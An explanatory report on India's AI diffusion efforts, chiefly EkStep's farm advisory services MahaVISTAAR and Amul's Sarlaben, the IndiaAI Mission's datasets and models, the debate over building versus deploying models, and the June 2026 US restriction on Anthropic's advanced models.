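Maruwada made his case in *Earn the trust of farmers for AI diffusion across farms* (2026), a column published in the newspaper Mint three days before his Delhi panel. He starts with Sarlaben, an assistant Amul had launched the week before. It answers farmers' questions about animal care and milk collection through an app or an ordinary phone call. It had to understand Gujarati dialects, work over patchy rural connections and give advice that farmers could stake their livelihoods on. He credits the quick launch to know-how reused from Maharashtra, as EkStep does in its note.

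He also spoke at a summit session on farming, where he compared AI with earlier agricultural revolutions. According to Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture Building Food Security and Climate Resilience*, he asked for open systems that can work together, because they would spread innovations between states and sectors faster than separate platforms would.

In these remarks and on his Delhi panel, Maruwada asked governments to keep investing in an AI service after they buy it, to stop building platforms that cannot exchange data or services, and to share what they have learned with the next adopter. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the state should fund Indian foundation models, or which jobs it should leave to companies.

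His talk at the Cypher conference in September 2025 might have covered this, but there is almost no public record of it. *Inside India's Biggest AI Summit* (Naik, 2025), the organisers' own round-up, describes more than a dozen sessions but not his.

EkStep's projects show one working division of labour. David Menezes told StratNewsGlobal that the foundation built DIKSHA and handed it to the central government in 2021. In farming, a national service called Bharat-VISTAAR is to answer questions about central government schemes through one helpline, while the states' services continue to advise on local weather, pesticides and market prices.

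The government accepts much of Maruwada's argument in principle. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Session Highlights Pathways to Scale AI* (2026), an official note, lists institutional reform, common standards and the spread of know-how among the things large deployments need. Compute still receives the largest share of the Mission's budget.

### What the Mission has delivered

AIKosh, the Mission's shared library, held about 890 datasets and 208 models in July 2025, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. By October the Press Information Bureau reported more than 3,000 datasets and 243 models, and by early 2026 the totals had reached 10,021 and 279. The number of datasets rose elevenfold in about eight months, while the number of models rose by a third.

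A dataset count is a poor measure of usefulness, since a ministry can upload one survey as a single file or as thirty state tables. A better measure is whether the library fills gaps that stop people from building things. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, describes one such gap. Chameli, a community worker from the Ho tribe, was helping to study people who forage for mushrooms that the Ho call *gein*, but no translation model could give her the Hindi word.

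Companies are unlikely to earn much from collecting Ho speech, so collecting it is a good use of public money. Similar work has begun for other languages. AIM reported that ARTPARK, a technology park at the Indian Institute of Science, was preparing to release 16,000 hours of spontaneous speech from 80 districts under an IT ministry project.

By late 2025 the Mission had expanded its first group of four model builders to twelve teams. In August 2026 ANI put the number of Indian models with government backing at 20, which is consistent with twelve teams if some are building more than one model. The best-known team is Sarvam AI. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, it has introduced a model with 105 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) that was trained and is hosted in Indian data centres.

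The same article describes Param2, a model for 22 Indian languages from BharatGen. IIT Bombay leads BharatGen, and at least six other institutes take part, according to the conference organiser Cypher. The Mission is backing both a private company and a group of public institutes to do similar work. BharatGen intends its model as public infrastructure, so it is closer to DPI than Sarvam is. Sarvam has to find paying customers, so it has more reason to keep its product useful after the grant ends.

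Applications have moved more slowly. The Mission had approved 30 by July 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau, and *From cybersecurity to cancer care* (Bose, 2025) reported the same number that December. They cover fields such as disaster management, public health, farming and governance. Thirty is a small number for a country that hopes to lead the world in using AI. Approval is also an early stage, and the count doesn't measure how many people use the finished tools.

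### Nine months, three months, three weeks

EkStep Foundation's 100 Diffusion Pathways initiative is meant to make each deployment speed up the next. Nilekani announced it at the Delhi summit in a conversation with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which is a founding partner of the initiative. A pathway counts towards the hundred once another organisation could use it as a genuine starting point. EkStep promises to report progress publicly but names no outside body to judge whether a pathway is good enough.

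The most fully documented pathway is Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR. Government bodies, research institutes and the officials who advise farmers had to agree on their roles before it could launch. The builders had to make it work across Marathi dialects and catch dangerous errors, such as advice to use the wrong dose of a product. A speaker cited in IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) praised Maharashtra for first organising its data and making existing farming knowledge easy to reach, and leaving advice tailored to each farmer's land until later.

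The launch times of nine months in Maharashtra, three in Ethiopia and three weeks at Amul all come from people at or close to EkStep. Maruwada gave all three in his column and Nilekani gave them on stage, while Menezes gave the Maharashtra and Amul figures in his interview. The figures may not measure the same thing. Maruwada counts from commitment to deployment. *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's report of Nilekani's remarks, says the nine months cover building and stabilising the system. If Amul's three weeks end at launch, the comparison overstates how much faster Amul was. EkStep also says in one place that Amul saved 97 per cent of the time, but cutting nine months, or 39 weeks, to three weeks saves 92 per cent.

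Menezes attributes Amul's speed partly to its well-organised data, and says the service followed a request from Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to AI News, the IT ministry also backed it. The prime minister's request alone could have saved weeks of meetings, and few later adopters will have that advantage.

MahaVISTAAR's history after launch is better evidence for sharing know-how. The service opened in May 2025 as a smartphone app and received a few hundred questions a day. Menezes said this rose to roughly 10,000 after a redesign for basic phones. Maharashtra introduced the voice service in February 2026, according to FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App*, about 18 months after the original commitment. Amul took phone calls from the start, and a pathway that taught the next state to do the same could save it much of a year in reaching farmers without smartphones.

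EkStep concludes more broadly that technology accounts for only about 30 per cent of what it takes to reach scale. The rest is data, language support, staff training, accountability and agreement within the organisation. The figure comes from a study of hundreds of AI uses, but Tanvi Lall of People+ai co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support. It's also unclear what the percentages measure, since trust and software have no common unit. The Maharashtra experience supports the general point well enough without the figure.

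### How many farmers use the services, and whether they benefit

EkStep reports that more than 3 million of Maharashtra's 16 million farmers now use MahaVISTAAR. FinTech BizNews made a weaker claim in February, reporting that 3 million had "accessed" the service. *AI Farmer* (Pawar, 2026) reports that the app was just passing one million downloads four months later. These figures are compatible, because farmers can share a phone or call the helpline. But at 10,000 questions a day, 3 million farmers would average one question each every 300 days, so most of them are probably not regular users.

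Amul's figure of 3.6 million is the number of milk producers who could benefit from Sarlaben. Amul's app had about a million downloads around the time Sarlaben launched, and many users presumably installed it for other reasons.

Even regular use would not prove that the advice helps. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, proposes judging farm AI by its effect on farmers' decisions. For a pest warning, that would mean checking whether farmers sprayed at a better time, and then whether they lost less of the crop or spent less on chemicals. EkStep's note contains no such results.

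They would not be very hard to get. A state could open a service one season earlier in randomly chosen districts than in the others, then compare harvests and costs. J-PAL (2026), a research network known for randomised trials, listed Maruwada on a summit panel about AI and work, so he could approach people able to run such a study.

A study would also need to look at who benefits. At the farming session, Soumya Swaminathan, a scientist who works on food security, warned that women farmers often lack formal title to their land, so they can be missing from the data. A state service that relies on land records, which IFPRI's speaker counted among the foundations of farm AI, runs this risk. Amul runs less of it because its records track milk deliveries and cattle, and most of its producers are women.

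### From EkStep to Sarvam

In 2023 Vivek Raghavan, then at EkStep, joined a call for government and business to build an Indian-language model together. He later founded Sarvam with Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of AI4Bharat, a research group working on Indian languages. Maruwada knew Kumar's work. The ASU+GSV Summit lists a conversation between the two men, from when Kumar was at AI4Bharat and Microsoft Research, about using AI for large public problems.

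The partnership Raghavan wanted now partly exists. Sarvam builds the models, and the Mission subsidises its GPU time. Raghavan's main argument is that India should not depend on foreign AI. Maruwada worked alongside Raghavan, but that is not evidence that he shares or rejects this view.

### Building models or using them

Ganesh Ramakrishnan, the IIT Bombay professor who leads BharatGen, made the case for building most directly. He told the Cypher audience in 2025 that India "must leap from being the use-case capital to an IP producer". He wants Indians to own the data, models and reasoning systems, and to share them with other developing countries. In *India as the 'AI Use Case Capital of the World'*, Mila Samdub attacks the slogan on different grounds, treating the promise of social and economic development as a form of AI hype.

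Amodei gave the best economic reply at the summit. He said in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) that even if models stopped improving, their economic effect could grow much larger, because organisations are slow to adopt them. He sells models, so wider adoption benefits him, but the argument holds for any supplier, since even an Indian model can't help a farmer unless some service uses it.

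The Wadhwani Foundation, a non-profit that supports entrepreneurs, favors a more limited role for the state. In *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*, it asks government to supply infrastructure and leave billion-parameter models to others. It particularly emphasizes speech tools for regional dialects.

The IT ministry's secretary wants India to lead in using AI and also to develop its own, according to *India has potential to become global use case capital for AI*. He pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that building models may cost less than people thought. Debjani Ghosh, a technology adviser at NITI Aayog, also argues for both research and deployment. She told the Carnegie Endowment that the goal is for India to be a developed nation by 2047. That leaves time for research to produce results, but doesn't settle how a ministry should divide next year's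 budget.

Small languages may be one area where India should build its own models. In February 2026 Maharashtra launched a model for Bhili, a tribal language, so that farmers could get advice in it. The Nandurbar district administration guided the work, with help from EkStep and Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme. EkStep emphasises deployment, but it helped to build this model because the service needed one. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, likewise sees openings for Indian companies in specialised models and Indian languages. Public money does most good in these areas, where foreign companies have little reason to invest. The case for competing with those companies on general-purpose models is weaker, unless India has reason to fear losing access to theirs.

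SFLC.in, a digital-rights group, doubts that DPI should be applied to AI at all. *DPI*, its response to the government's December 2025 white paper on shared AI infrastructure, calls DPI a "pipe dream" for inclusion and sovereignty. That is too sweeping, given how many people use UPI, but AI does differ from payments in a way that matters for Maruwada's shared rails. A payment either reaches the right account or fails, whereas crop advice can sound sensible and be wrong, and the right advice changes with the soil, the season and the pest. IFPRI's panel concluded that experts have to keep checking such systems. Ethiopia can copy Maharashtra's software and its list of known failures, but it still needs Ethiopian agronomists to check the advice.

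### The loss of Anthropic's top models in June 2026

Shaastra reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order to 12 June. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July.

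This is the strongest evidence so far for Raghavan's concern. Indian customers did not cause the loss and could not reverse it. Many were exposed. Amodei had said in February that Indian use of Claude, Anthropic's model, had doubled in four months and was weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics.

It is weaker evidence for any particular Indian model. The order removed the most capable systems, and a 105-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages would not necessarily have replaced them for a programmer. Farm advice, however, seldom needs the most advanced model. An open model from any country would also have stayed available, as long as someone in India had a copy and the machines to run it.

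The cheapest protection is therefore being able to switch models. A diffusion pathway could require each service to pass its safety tests on at least two models, one of them running on Indian machines. This would fit Maruwada's preference for open systems that work together, although he does not appear to have commented on the June order. EkStep's reading and mathematics programme for schools in Telangana and Karnataka, which listens to children read aloud, already needs no foreign connection because it can run offline on local servers. EkStep designed it that way because the schools had poor internet.

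Switching to a second model also has limits, because someone has to keep that model up to date, and a service in Bhili or Ho may have only one model that works. Training models in India does not bring full independence either, since the Mission's GPUs are mostly American designs and the US government controls their export. But a finished model keeps running if the supply of new chips stops, while access to a rented model can end overnight, as it did in June.
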